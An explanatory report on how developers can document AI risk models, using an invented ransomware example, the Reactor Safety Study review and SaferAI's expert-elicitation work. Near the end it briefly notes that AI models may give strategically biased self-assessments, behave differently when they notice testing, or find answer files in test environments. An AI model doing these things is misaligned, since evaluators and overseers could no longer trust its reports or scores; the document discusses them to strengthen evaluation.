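# Documenting proprietary AI risk models so that reviewers can reproduce them

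## AI risk models and what it means to reproduce one

An AI risk model is a structured account of how an AI model, the trained system behind a chatbot or coding agent for example, could lead to serious harm. Its builders break the path from the AI model to the harm into steps, give each step a number or a rating, and use these to calculate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Engineers have used this method on nuclear reactors since the 1970s. AI developers and outside researchers are now trying it on harms such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. Developers mostly keep their own risk models private, so anyone who wants to check one depends on what its builders wrote down and how much of it they share.

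The arithmetic in an AI risk model is usually simple. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk by multiplying three things: how often someone or something sets off a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the sequence runs to its end, and the size of the harm if it does. For deliberate misuse, they split the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each attacker makes per year. Inputs like these are the model's parameters. The team estimates them without AI assistance (the baseline) and with it, and the difference between the two resulting risks is the risk that AI adds.

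A model evaluation is narrower than a risk model. It tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, for instance how many of a fixed set of hacking exercises it can solve. A high score shows that a capability exists, but not how many criminals would use it, how well their victims defend themselves, or what a successful attack costs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, therefore treats capabilities as sources of risk rather than as risk itself. Evaluation results still matter a lot because they are used to estimate a risk model's parameters. Murray and colleagues asked experts questions of roughly this form: if this coding task is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve, how likely is it that a criminal group with full access could develop this type of malware? The answers turn a test score into a probability,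 and somebody has to make that conversion by judgement.

The risk report a developer publishes for outsiders typically sets out a conclusion, some of the evidence and an argument connecting them, but it can leave out most of the parameters and all of the arithmetic. Readers can judge from the report whether the argument sounds reasonable, but they need the risk model itself to check the risk estimate.

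### A ransomware example

Suppose a developer wants to know how much its AI model adds to losses from ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In this imaginary example, criminals attempt 400 attacks a year and use the model in half of them. Without AI, 5% of attempts succeed. The developer believes that AI assistance multiplies the success rate by 1.6, to 8%. Each successful attack costs the victim €2 million.

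Of the 200 AI-assisted attempts, 10 would have succeeded anyway. With AI, 16 do. The six extra successes cost €12 million a year on average:

400 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.6 × €2 million = €12 million a year

The factor is 0.6 rather than 1.6 because only the increase counts as the AI model's contribution. Total expected losses, AI-assisted or not, rise from €40 million to €52 million.

The five parameters would come from very different sources. The 400 might come from police or insurers' records, the €2 million from insurance claims, the one-half from a security firm's informed guess, and the 1.6 from a panel of experts who had looked at the AI model's evaluation results. A reader who sees only the product, €12 million, can't tell which parameters were counts and which were guesses.

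Real risk models of this kind are larger but have the same structure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sketches a very similar one in words, in which moderately resourced gangs use AI to harvest email addresses, write malware and compose phishing messages aimed at small and medium-sized firms. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine full models, including one of ransomware. Each model splits an attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, and gives each parameter a range instead of a single value. Monte Carlo simulation combines the ranges by repeatedly drawing a random value for every parameter and recalculating the result. This produces a spread of possible losses, so the builders can state the probability that a year's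 damage will exceed a given sum.

### Who wants to check it, and why they often can't

Developers have several reasons to keep a risk model private, some better than others. It may contain test methods and usage data that competitors would want. A good risk model of an attack necessarily describes the attack, including which step is hardest and how far AI helps with it. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop pointed out that a developer who discloses a risk scenario before a fix is in place may face legal or reputational consequences, and so has a motive to say nothing. They also thought that a risk model's structure may often be more useful to share than its raw parameter values, which tend to be more sensitive. Ziosi and colleagues say that no one has yet solved the problem of giving outside assessors deep enough access without losing intellectual property or enabling misuse.

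However, at least four groups have a reason to examine the risk model. Internal reviewers (auditors, or a safety team that did not build the model) need to know whether the €12 million figure is sound before the company acts on it. Outside evaluators can do the same job with less of a stake in the answer. Regulators have to decide whether a developer has met its obligations, and may want to compare different developers' estimates. The public, including researchers, customers and potential victims, mostly wants to know whether the figure has any basis.

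Some of the workshop's participants argued that developers should be responsible for producing at least a baseline risk model, which outside evaluators should then test, challenge or extend using their own information. They also warned against letting one organisation sell services to a developer and later audit that developer. This separation is sensible but may be hard to arrange soon because, according to Ziosi and colleagues, only a handful of well-resourced organisations have the expertise and computing power for rigorous outside evaluation.

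### Four kinds of checking

People use "reproduce" loosely, and the looseness causes trouble, because a risk estimate can pass one kind of check easily and fail another badly.

A risk model is traceable if a reviewer can follow each number back to its source and to the reason for using it. In the ransomware example, a reviewer who wants to know where the 1.6 came from should be able to find the evaluation results, the experts' individual answers, and a note on why the team took the middle of those answers rather than the highest. If the records are bad, she finds only the number in a spreadsheet. Tracing exposes numbers with no source and numbers borrowed from a different setting, such as a success rate for attacks on hospitals used in a risk model about small manufacturers. It does not show that the source is good, because even a fully documented number can come from a poor guess.

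Recalculation means applying the developer's method to the developer's inputs to reproduce the developer's result. In this example, it takes a minute and should give €12 million. Suppose the developer's documents describe the method correctly, but the spreadsheet multiplies by 1.6 instead of 0.6. The published figure would then be €32 million, and a reviewer recalculating from the documents would catch the error immediately. The reviewer would also catch an undocumented manual adjustment. But if the documented method itself is wrong, the reviewer will repeat the mistake.

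In re-estimation, the reviewer derives the inputs again from the underlying evidence and checks whether the result holds. She reads the evaluation results and the experts' reasoning, then makes her own estimate of the multiplier. If her estimate is 1.3, the extra loss halves to €6 million. This is a far stronger check, but it requires far more access because she has to see the evidence as well as the numbers.

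Murray and colleagues ran a small test of whether expert review of this kind works. They asked one of their cybersecurity experts to assess twelve probabilities, and for three of them they secretly substituted a false estimate and a matching false rationale. He objected to all three. Recalculating the results would not have exposed these errors, because the arithmetic can be correct even when the inputs are false. But the test involved only one expert and three planted errors, and a reviewer who catches only 40% of such errors would still catch all three about 6% of the time. Murray and colleagues limit their conclusion to cybersecurity, where experts can compare estimates with real incidents.

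Re-estimation tends to miss structural faults, because a reviewer who is given five parameters to estimate will usually estimate them without questioning the model's structure. Finding such faults requires an independent rebuild, in which someone constructs a separate risk model of the same harm and compares the results. The ransomware example assumes 400 attempts whether or not AI is available. A second team might think that AI draws in new attackers, and that 100 of the AI-assisted attempts would otherwise never have happened. Losses without AI would then be €30 million instead of €40 million, losses with AI would still be €52 million, and the AI model's contribution would be €22 million. The original estimate of €12 million would be too low by almost half, even though all five of its parameters could be exactly right.

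Rebuilding a risk model takes a lot of work, and disagreement between two models doesn't settle which one is right. Jackson and colleagues argue that disagreement is still useful because it identifies the structural assumptions that matter most, and that agreement between models built on different assumptions justifies more confidence. They add that two teams may differ widely on annual damage and still rank the countermeasures in the same order, which may be all a decision-maker needs. That seems right, provided the two teams are really independent. If both took the 5% from the same incident database, their agreement on it is only weak evidence that it is correct.

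### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

The demand for risk models that outsiders can follow is much older than AI. In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400. Its team estimated the probability and consequences of accidents at American nuclear power plants using fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes, and event trees, which trace an initiating event forward to its possible outcomes. In its press release, the NRC called the study realistic and its conclusion reassuring. Critics disputed both claims. In 1977, after members of Congress raised misgivings, the NRC set up a seven-member review group under the physicist Harold Lewis.

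In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the Reactor Safety Study's method as sound and a real advance, but called the study "inscrutable". It was nearly a foot thick and had neither consecutive page numbers nor an index. Readers who wanted to know how the team had treated a subject had to go from the main report to one appendix and then another, without finding a definitive answer. One appendix repeated about thirty pages of the main report word for word, and another cited both places without mentioning that they were identical. The group held that a serious fellow worker should be able to reproduce the calculations without undue hardship, though a footnote concedes that how much hardship is reasonable is debatable. They found that reproducing them was too often impossible, and as far as they knew, every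 outside reviewer had had the same difficulty.

The Lewis committee wrote that being unable to trace a result does not show that the result is faulty, but only removes a reason to trust it. The committee could not say whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, only that the study greatly understated the uncertainty. Interviewed for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the study's findings might be right and that there was no way of measuring whether they were. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* compared the committee's findings with an earlier review by the Electric Power Research Institute. The two reviews agreed on most issues, but the comparison put any optimism in the WASH-1400 numbers at less than a factor of 4 and judged them most likely quite pessimistic.

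The group also found a calculation that anyone could reproduce but that was wrong. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled the reactor's eleven pressure relief valves, seven early on and the last four after 5.5 hours. To estimate the probability that those four would have failed sooner, when the reactor was boiling off coolant faster, the WASH-1400 team assumed an exponential law, the usual formula for random failures at a constant rate, and used the observed 5.5 hours as the average time to failure. Under that law, the chance of failing before the average time is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%, whatever the average is.

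The 63% is wrong because the calculation assumes that the valves failed at random. They worked on compressed air from a shared tank, which ran out because the valves had opened so often to keep the pressure down. Lewis and colleagues compared the calculation to watching a car go 250 miles on a full tank and concluding that it has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next one. (The formula gives closer to 14%, a minor slip that recalculation would find.) Tracing the 5.5 hours leads to a true observation, and recalculating gives the same 63%, so a reviewer would find the error only by asking how the valves work. The group made the same point about review in general, saying that criticism from peers does not ensure that work is right, only that it meets the normal standards of the trade.

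In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress the commission's response. The commissioners accepted the review group's findings, withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary, and said they did not regard the study's figure for overall accident risk as reliable. From then on, staff were to send out the study only with the review group's report. The commissioners still supported wider use of the study's method in regulation.

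The current US guidance is the third revision of the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.200, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), which sets a standard similar to that of Lewis's group. Position C.1.2.12 calls for documentation detailed enough that the results "can easily be reproduced and justified". Analysts should reference their sources and keep them retrievable, describe the method behind each part of the work, and record and justify their assumptions. The NRC condenses this into three requirements under the heading "Traceability and Justification". The right-hand column below applies them to the ransomware example.

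| What the NRC expects | What it would mean for the ransomware example |
|---|---|
| Enough documentation for independent peer reviews | All five parameters, their sources and the formula, in a form that a stranger to the project can follow |
| The interim results, in enough detail to make the final results traceable and defensible, and the final results, insights and sources of uncertainty | The 10 successes without AI and the 16 with it, as well as the €12 million, and the range of values the experts gave for the 1.6 |
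| Where analysts made a "walkdown" (a physical inspection of the plant), a full description of the process and results | There is no plant to inspect; the nearest equivalent is probably a record of how testers ran the evaluations |

The second row includes interim results because they help reviewers locate a discrepancy. A reviewer who gets €32 million instead of the documented €12 million can tell that something is wrong, but needs an interim result, such as "six extra successes", to know where to look.

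The guide also has a practical use. If a risk model is well documented and has been peer reviewed, NRC staff can skip an in-depth review of the whole model and concentrate on the key assumptions and the areas where the peer reviewers had concerns. The guide calls a source of uncertainty "key" only if the choice of approach is known to change the risk picture enough to influence a decision. For example, whether AI draws in new attackers would be a key source of uncertainty if the developer had set itself a limit of €15 million. Compliance with the guide is voluntary, and the NRC will accept other methods that give it a sufficient basis for its findings.

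### Why this is harder for AI

The guide lets reactor analysts cite existing methodology documents instead of explaining every method from scratch. AI developers have few such documents to cite. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for state-of-the-art methods, but Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is. Researchers have not agreed on whether to diagram risks as fault trees, event trees or Bayesian networks (maps of which variables influence which others). Each comes with its own assumptions about how harms unfold, and two groups that model the same scenario in different forms will have trouble comparing their results. The nuclear methods do not carry over directly, because they work best where engineers can specify in advance how a system may fail, which they can't do for a general-purpose AI model in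 open-ended use.

Reviewers also have little history to check an AI risk model against. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. Even for ordinary cybercrime, the common vulnerability databases typically do not record whether the attacker used AI. Ziosi and colleagues call the field nascent and consider the limits of expert elicitation (structured procedures for obtaining probability judgements from experts) underexplored for AI.

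Judgement therefore fills the gaps, and it varies a good deal. Murray and colleagues had nine cybersecurity experts estimate the parameters of one of their cyber risk models in two rounds, with a discussion in between. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, and their estimates diverged further as the hypothetical AI model became more capable. The team also used language models as experts. Their probability estimates were close to the humans', but their estimates of how much AI would increase the quantities were often much lower. Jackson and colleagues consider it circular to use AI models to estimate the risks of AI models, but they don't rule out the practice.

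Multiplying averages together, as the ransomware example does, is a further judgement, because it is safe only if the parameters vary independently. Five parameters form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters form forty-five. Most current AI risk models assume independence, but Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection.

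Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers from their nine cyber risk models for decisions at this stage. They published the numbers because specific figures let experts find exactly where they disagree. Experts can do that only if the figures come with the reasoning behind them. A nuclear analyst can cite a known method, but an AI developer has to write out the method, the model's structure and the reasons for each judgement, because a reviewer can't look them up anywhere else.

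## Recording assumptions and expert judgements

An assumption register lists every parameter in a risk model and records where its value came from and why the team chose it. Jackson and colleagues propose a similar system, in which a model's maintainers would track the assumptions behind each parameter, the evidence for them and how confident the team is. They consider this more tractable than testing a risk model against real outcomes. This seems plausible, because the team only has to document its work and doesn't need data on catastrophes that haven't happened.

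A reviewer needs more than these three items. Without a definition and a unit she can't tell what the number measures, and without the rejected alternatives she can't tell whether the team considered the value that she would have picked. The record also needs an owner who can answer questions, a date, and an event that would make the value invalid. A complete record for the 1.6 success multiplier in the ransomware example might look like this (all the details are invented):

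| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition and unit | Success rate of ransomware attempts that use the AI model, divided by the success rate of the same gangs without AI. A ratio, so no unit. Covers attacks on firms with fewer than 250 staff, with the safeguards in place at release |
| Value and range | 1.6, with a range of 1.1 to 2.4 (the lowest and highest final answers from the panel) |
| Source | Seven security experts, two rounds of estimates, October 2026. They had the AI model's results on a set of hacking exercises |
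| Reason for the choice | Median of the final answers, so that no single expert can move the result far. No field data exist |
| Alternatives rejected | The mean of the same answers, 1.79. The ratio of exercise scores with and without AI, 3.0, because nobody defends the systems in the exercises |
| Confidence | Low. Three of the seven experts answered 2.2 or more |
| Owner | The head of cyber risk modelling, by name |
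| Date | 12 October 2026 |
| Invalid if | A new version of the AI model solves noticeably more exercises, someone publishes a way round the safeguards, or incident data put the success rate of AI-assisted attempts below 5.5% or above 12% |

The 5.5% and 12% come from applying the two ends of the range to the 5% success rate without AI, so anyone with good incident data can check them.

Most participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that changes in the evidence, such as a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack, should trigger an update, and that a calendar alone should not. By contrast, the US nuclear rules listed in the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.200 require holders of one type of reactor licence to upgrade their risk assessment every four years. Four years is far too long for AI, but a maximum time between updates still seems worth having, because a change in the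 evidence only triggers an update if somebody notices it.

### Some real records

SaferAI, the research organisation behind the two December 2025 papers by Murray and colleagues, printed a few of its parameter records in the methodology paper. One covers "execution", the step in which attackers get malicious code to run on a victim's machines. Murray and colleagues put the chance of success without AI at 50%, with a range of 20% to 90%, listed the evidence, and warned that the source material was weak. The warning is useful, and more developers should include one like it. The printed records do not include an owner, a date, rejected alternatives or conditions for expiry.

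These records also show why an estimate needs a stated reason as well as a source. Part of the evidence for the 50% is that only 6% of one security vendor's alerts concerned suspicious scripts in PowerShell, a Windows tool that attackers often misuse. To test their expert reviewer, the team falsified this record by raising the estimate to 85% and citing the same 6% in support. The same figure can therefore make either estimate look well sourced. The reviewer suggested 60%, but he had an easier job than most reviewers because the team had warned him that some values might be false.

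A reviewer who traces the 6% will also find a small error in the genuine record, which gives it as a figure for the first quarter of 2025 but credits it to an article from August 2024. Either the date or the source must be wrong.

A second discrepancy, in the cyber paper, could matter more. To decide which of their human experts' answers applied to the best AI models at the time, Murray and colleagues ranked 47 test tasks by difficulty and set the cut-off at the 14th. They then chose a task that they rank 13th in the text but 16th in a table. If 16th is right, under their rule they should have chosen a much easier task, ranked third, and used a different set of answers. Readers can find both problems only because SaferAI published its workings.

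### Finding the key assumptions

Regulatory Guide 1.200 directs reviewers to the key assumptions, which are those where a reasonable alternative could change the decision. A developer who labels them badly will therefore waste the reviewers' time or hide the weak points. American nuclear analysts usually call an alternative reasonable if specialists broadly accept it and its technical basis is at least as sound as that of the assumption in use. The first condition is too strict for AI risk models, since few approaches have broad acceptance yet, but the second can be used alone.

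Suppose again that the developer has set a limit of €15 million a year for the AI model's contribution to ransomware losses. The simplest test is to change one parameter at a time and find the value at which the estimate rises from €12 million to the limit.

| Parameter | Value used | Reaches €15 million at | Plausible range (invented) | Key? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 400 | 500 | 360 to 440 | No |
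| Share of attempts using the AI model | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.3 to 0.7 | Yes |
| Success rate without AI | 5% | 6.25% | 4% to 6% | No |
| Success multiplier | 1.6 | 1.75 | 1.1 to 2.4 | Yes |
| Cost per successful attack | €2 million | €2.5 million | €1.7 million to €2.3 million | No |

Four of the parameters have to rise by 25% to reach the limit, but the multiplier has to rise by just 9%, because only the part of it above 1 counts as the AI model's contribution.

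Testing parameters one at a time can miss the effects of combinations. Neither the number of attempts nor the cost per attack is key in the table, but with 440 attempts and €2.3 million per attack, the estimate is €15.2 million. It would therefore be sensible to test pairs as well, or to run the full simulation and see which inputs push the results above the limit.

This may not produce a short list. In SaferAI's nine cyber risk models, the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage per attack all contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total.

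### Scenarios left out and connections ignored

Some of the most important assumptions have no numerical value, so a register organised by parameter will omit them unless the team gives them their own entries. Each of these entries should state the choice, the main alternative, the reason for the choice, and whether it probably makes the estimate too high or too low.

The first judgement to record is the choice of scenarios. Murray and colleagues combined types of attacker, target and attack into 560 possible cybercrime scenarios, and modelled nine. They favoured attacks with a historical record, removed unrealistic combinations and near-duplicates, and kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers noticeably. Their risk models indicated that the AI models of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but we can infer little from this about the other 551,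 because the team chose the nine partly for the help they expected AI to give attackers.

Participants in the 2026 workshop thought that many current risk models may give lower bounds, because they cover only part of the possible harm. SaferAI left out entirely new kinds of attack, which makes its estimates too low. But the team also assumed that attackers have complete access to the AI model's dangerous capabilities, whatever its safeguards, and that defenders don't respond with new defences. Both assumptions make the estimates too high. The team explains each choice, but nobody can tell from the explanations which effect is larger.

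The documentation should also record which parameters are assumed to be independent. SaferAI partly avoided this assumption. Experts estimated the chance of success at each step of an attack given that the previous step had worked. Each draw in the simulation takes all its parameters from a single expert, so that one person's high estimates stay together. But the team did not model any link between the probability of success and the number of attackers, although they note that a higher probability would be expected to attract more attackers.

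In a LessWrong discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one participant argued that this kind of link undermines the whole approach for cybercrime. The number of attacks may rise sharply once an attack becomes very profitable, so multiplying separate factors could be less informative than asking experts directly about total damage. This concern is serious, because allowing for attackers whom AI draws in raised the estimate in the ransomware example from €12 million to €22 million. Independence is therefore clearly a key assumption. However, asking only for the total would leave a reviewer unable to trace how the experts reached it. With little extra work, a developer could do both by asking the same panel for the total and recording how far it is from the calculated figure.

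### What to keep from an expert panel

Most panels follow some version of the Delphi method. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) gives its core principles as repeated rounds, anonymised feedback and controlled interaction. SaferAI's two rounds followed a variant called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), in which experts don't have to agree or change their minds after the discussion.

SaferAI's team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one risk model, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Each expert had to estimate its ten parameters at five levels of AI capability, each represented by a test task. That comes to 50 estimates per expert in each round, or up to 900 from all nine over the two rounds, each with four numbers and a written reason. To save effort, the team skipped any probability that was already at least 85% without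 AI. They still estimated that one risk model takes up to a month of part-time work.

A developer's records of expert judgements should start with how the panel was selected. Murray and colleagues call their panel of nine a convenience sample, and 34 of the people they approached did not take part. If people who think AI matters a lot for cybercrime were more likely to accept, the estimates may be too high. A reviewer can look into this if she has the selection criteria and the list of people approached.

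A reviewer also needs the questions exactly as the experts saw them. SaferAI asked for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence, between 50% and 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. An expert who gives a range of 1.1 to 2.4 with 60% confidence is much less certain than one who gives the same range with 95% confidence, so a register that keeps only the range omits how certain the expert was. Small details of wording also matter. In its questions about the hardest task an AI model could solve, SaferAI defined "solve" as succeeding more than nine times in ten. An expert who took it to mean succeeding once would have imagined a much weaker AI model.

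The file should include the briefing material, because experts are meant to rely on it. SaferAI gave its panel historical rates, incident reports and some practice in estimating probabilities. Even so, one expert gave a figure that was only a third of the value without AI, apparently having overlooked that value, and another gave identical answers for all five levels of capability. The file should also include every individual answer, partly because an average would hide oddities like these, and partly because experts differ in how well they know their own limits. SaferAI checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, so some disagreed strongly with the group and were still quite confident.

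Experts' answers from before the discussion are worth keeping alongside their final ones, because reviewers can't tell from the final answers alone whether the panel converged or agreed all along. If seven experts' answers range from 1.1 to 3 before the discussion and from 1.5 to 1.7 after it, the experts may have learned from each other, or they may have deferred to the most confident person.

The rule for combining the experts' answers can determine the outcome. Suppose that the seven experts in the ransomware example gave final answers of 1.1, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. The median is 1.6, which leads to €12 million. The mean is 1.79, which leads to €15.7 million and breaks the developer's limit. The register's reason for using the median is that no single expert can move it far, but here three of the seven experts gave answers above 2. If each expert is equally likely to be right,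 the mean is the correct input for an expected loss, because the loss rises linearly with the multiplier. The developer would need a better reason to use the median, and should have chosen the rule before seeing the answers.

Finally, the file should record experts' disagreements and the reasons for them. SaferAI's experts disagreed about whether AI would bring in new ransomware gangs. Some argued that the main barrier isn't technical, since the criminal groups that supply ransomware want partners with money and a reputation, and one group had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought that newcomers could manage without a partner by reusing freely available old code. If the file gave only an average of their estimates, reviewers wouldn't see that evidence about how gangs recruit could settle much of the disagreement.

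### The seismic-hazard procedure

American earthquake specialists ran into the same difficulties in the 1980s. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute, working for the power companies, each used experts to estimate how often strong shaking would hit nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Their average results for the same sites differed widely. In the Livermore study, the estimates of one of the five ground-motion experts had raised the average considerably. The NRC, the Department of Energy and the institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), chaired by Robert Budnitz, who had sat on Lewis's review group in the 1970s. In its 1997 guidance, the committee blamed such problems more on procedure than on seismology.

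A SSHAC study separates roles that an ordinary panel mixes together. Proponents argue for a particular interpretation, resource experts supply data, and evaluators weigh the interpretations against each other. The evaluators are meant to represent the centre, body and range of what informed specialists would defend, rather than their own favourite view. They set out the alternatives as branches of a tree, give each branch a weight and write down their reasons. The committee defined four levels of study. In the two most demanding, the evaluators work through a series of workshops, and a peer review panel follows them from the start so that it can object before the result is fixed.

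The first workshop on the ransomware multiplier might establish which data exist. At the second, two people who disagree about AI's effect would make their cases, one that it barely helps attackers and the other that it more than doubles their success. The evaluators might then propose weights of 0.4 on a multiplier of 1.3, 0.4 on 1.6 and 0.2 on 2.4. At the third workshop, they would learn that these weights give an average multiplier of 1.64 and a loss of €12.8 million, and would have to defend them. A reviewer who disagrees can change a weight and recalculate the loss, which she couldn't do if only a median were recorded.

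The most demanding studies can take years, but AI developers release new AI models every few months. A developer could reasonably save such studies for parts of the risk model that outlast any one AI model, such as the choice of scenarios and the losses without AI, and use a quicker expert panel for the rest.

### Named or anonymous experts

SSHAC's evaluators put their names to their weights and have to defend them. But Delphi panels normally hide who gave which answer, so that junior members don't defer to senior ones and nobody sticks to a first guess out of pride. There are other reasons for anonymity in AI risk. An expert may work for a competitor or hope to be hired by the developer, and someone who estimates how hard it is to make a weapon may not want strangers to know they did so.

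A reviewer can't check experts for conflicts of interest if she doesn't know who they are. The best compromise is probably to publish the experts' names, employers and interests, publish their answers under codes, and let the reviewer see which code belongs to whom. Codes give little protection in a panel of nine, because colleagues may recognise each other's arguments. SaferAI's published summary of its panel's discussion gives the arguments on each parameter without attributing them to anyone. That protects the experts, but readers can't match each expert's reasons to their estimates, as they could if both were published under codes.

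### AI-simulated experts

For the other eight cyber risk models, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, instead of a human panel. Claude produced estimates in the roles of five different security specialists, and one human expert checked all the estimates for implausible values. The team could compare the two methods only on the risk model that the human panel had worked on. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Together, these differences made the human panel's estimated increase in total risk more than ten times as large in some cases.

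A developer who uses simulated experts should save the exact version of the AI model, the date, the settings, the full prompts, the character descriptions, and every answer, including discarded ones. The answers matter most because a reviewer can't count on getting them again. Companies retire AI models, and SaferAI's method deliberately uses a setting that makes the answers vary between runs.

The prompts can influence the result in ways that reviewers would suspect only if they read them. In the version that Murray and colleagues printed, the AI model is told that it has been overconfident in the past and is asked to allow for "real-world friction", such as errors that take attackers time to fix. In two of the nine cyber risk models, AI assistance appeared to lower the risk. The team attributed this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would cause attackers operational friction.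 If the cyber work used the same wording, that view may have come from the prompt.

Using AI models as simulated experts also means that AI is estimating its own risk, which Jackson and colleagues call circular. They add that more capable models may recognise that they are part of a risk assessment and could then give strategically biased answers. The worst case would be a developer that justifies releasing a model with that model's own risk estimate. Using another company's model helps somewhat, although models trained on similar text may share the same blind spots. SaferAI found that its simulated experts gave similar answers when the team swapped one hacking test for another, but a biased estimator can also be consistent. The better check is to ask human experts a sample of the same questions and publish both sets of answers. *Scalable Delphi* cites an earlier study in which simulated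 panels' ratings agreed only moderately with humans', so developers should probably repeat this check for each new risk model.

### Can anyone reproduce a judgement?

These records make an expert judgement only partly reproducible. A reviewer can repeat the procedure with the same questions and briefing material and a new panel, and she can repeat the arithmetic to confirm that the median of the seven answers is 1.6. But the new panel may hold different opinions, and even the original experts might answer differently now that they have heard each other's arguments.

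New panels do disagree with old ones. When SaferAI compared its simulated experts with two groups of human experts in earlier work, the simulated answers closely matched only one group. Jackson and colleagues conclude from such differences that even the human estimates are an uncertain basis for comparison.

A second panel is still informative if the first one left good records. Suppose the second panel answers the same question about ransomware. If its median is 1.4, the estimate falls from €12 million to €8 million, and the decision to release the AI model stands. If its median is 1.9, the estimate rises to €18 million, which is over the limit. Neither panel has made a mistake, but the decision would then have depended on which seven people the developer happened to invite.

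## Recording the test results used as evidence

The experts in the ransomware example had seen how the AI model did in a set of hacking exercises, so a reviewer who wants to check the 1.6 has to check those results too. Suppose the AI model solved 30 of 40 exercises, and people with roughly the skills of a ransomware gang solved 10 without it. Dividing 30 by 10 gives the ratio of 3.0 that the register lists among the rejected alternatives. Another team of testers could easily have got 20 or 38 from the same AI model, even though the 30 looks firmer than an expert's guess.

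### What to save about a test

Developers usually have several versions of an AI model, such as snapshots from training, a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests, and the one they release. The record therefore has to name the exact version tested and list the safeguards that were on. The register's definition of the 1.6 assumes the safeguards in place at release. If the model solved its 30 exercises with the safeguards off, the score reflects the help available to a gang that has already bypassed them. If the safeguards were on and the model refused six exercises, the score may understate how much help such a gang could get.

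The record should also include the prompts, the tools that the AI model could use, the limits on time and computing, and the number of attempts per exercise. Without these, readers can't tell whether two scores measure the same thing. In their paper on nine cyber risk models, Murray and colleagues give Claude 4.5's score on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking exercises, as about 60% in one place and 55% in another. Both figures may be right, for instance if the tests allowed different numbers of attempts, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

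If another AI model marks the answers, the developer should save that model's version and instructions, and compare a sample of its marks with human ones. The developer should record the human baseline in just as much detail, including people's time limits and incentives. If the people who solved 10 exercises had an hour each and little reason to try hard, a better-motivated group might have solved 15, and the ratio would fall from 3.0 to 2.0.

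The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a joint network of government evaluators from nine countries and the EU, published guidance for outside testers in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping full logs of what the AI model received, produced and did, along with the version of the test code and all the settings. Some failures are visible only in logs, such as when an AI model looks up the answers online or finds a solution file left in the test environment. If an AI model solved 30 exercises and the logs show that it solved 4 of them this way, its score should be 26. An AI model may also behave differently when it notices that it is being tested, and evaluators can't rule this out just because it never mentions the test.

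### STREAM

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (August 2025) proposed a standard for the reports that developers publish alongside new AI models. It covers benchmark tests (fixed sets of questions or tasks) of chemical and biological capabilities. The team consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria in six categories. A report that meets a criterion's minimum gets half a point, and one that also supplies all or most of the further details gets a full point. The table has one example from each category.

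| Category | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The capability that the test measures, and the kind of attacker and attack it bears on | Why the test is a suitable measure, and its main limitations |
| Test construction and scoring | Who wrote the answer key or marking scheme | Any checks on its quality |
| Elicitation (getting the AI model to do its best) | A list of methods, including prompts and tools | How the testers designed the prompts, the limits on time and computing, and the sampling settings |
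| Performance | A measure of uncertainty around the score | The number of complete runs |
| Baseline | How many people took the test, and their qualifications | How the testers recruited them |
| Interpretation | Which results would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered these in advance |

Readers can often tell what the developer did from the minimum information, but they need the rest to judge how well the developer did it. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it earns full credit on every applicable criterion. They score only the reporting, so a developer can get full marks for an honest account of a bad test. They also require all the information to be in one document, so a human baseline in the benchmark's original paper doesn't count if the developer leaves it out of that document.

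One criterion is to include a sample question and answer. McCaslin and colleagues use an invented question about modifying a pathogen to show how to redact samples on dangerous topics. They black out the pathogen and the changes to it, but leave in what the answer has to cover and the approximate length of each missing passage. They also note that the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty and that its level of technical detail is typical of the test. Readers can then see that answering the test questions requires a long, practical protocol rather than a fact from a textbook.

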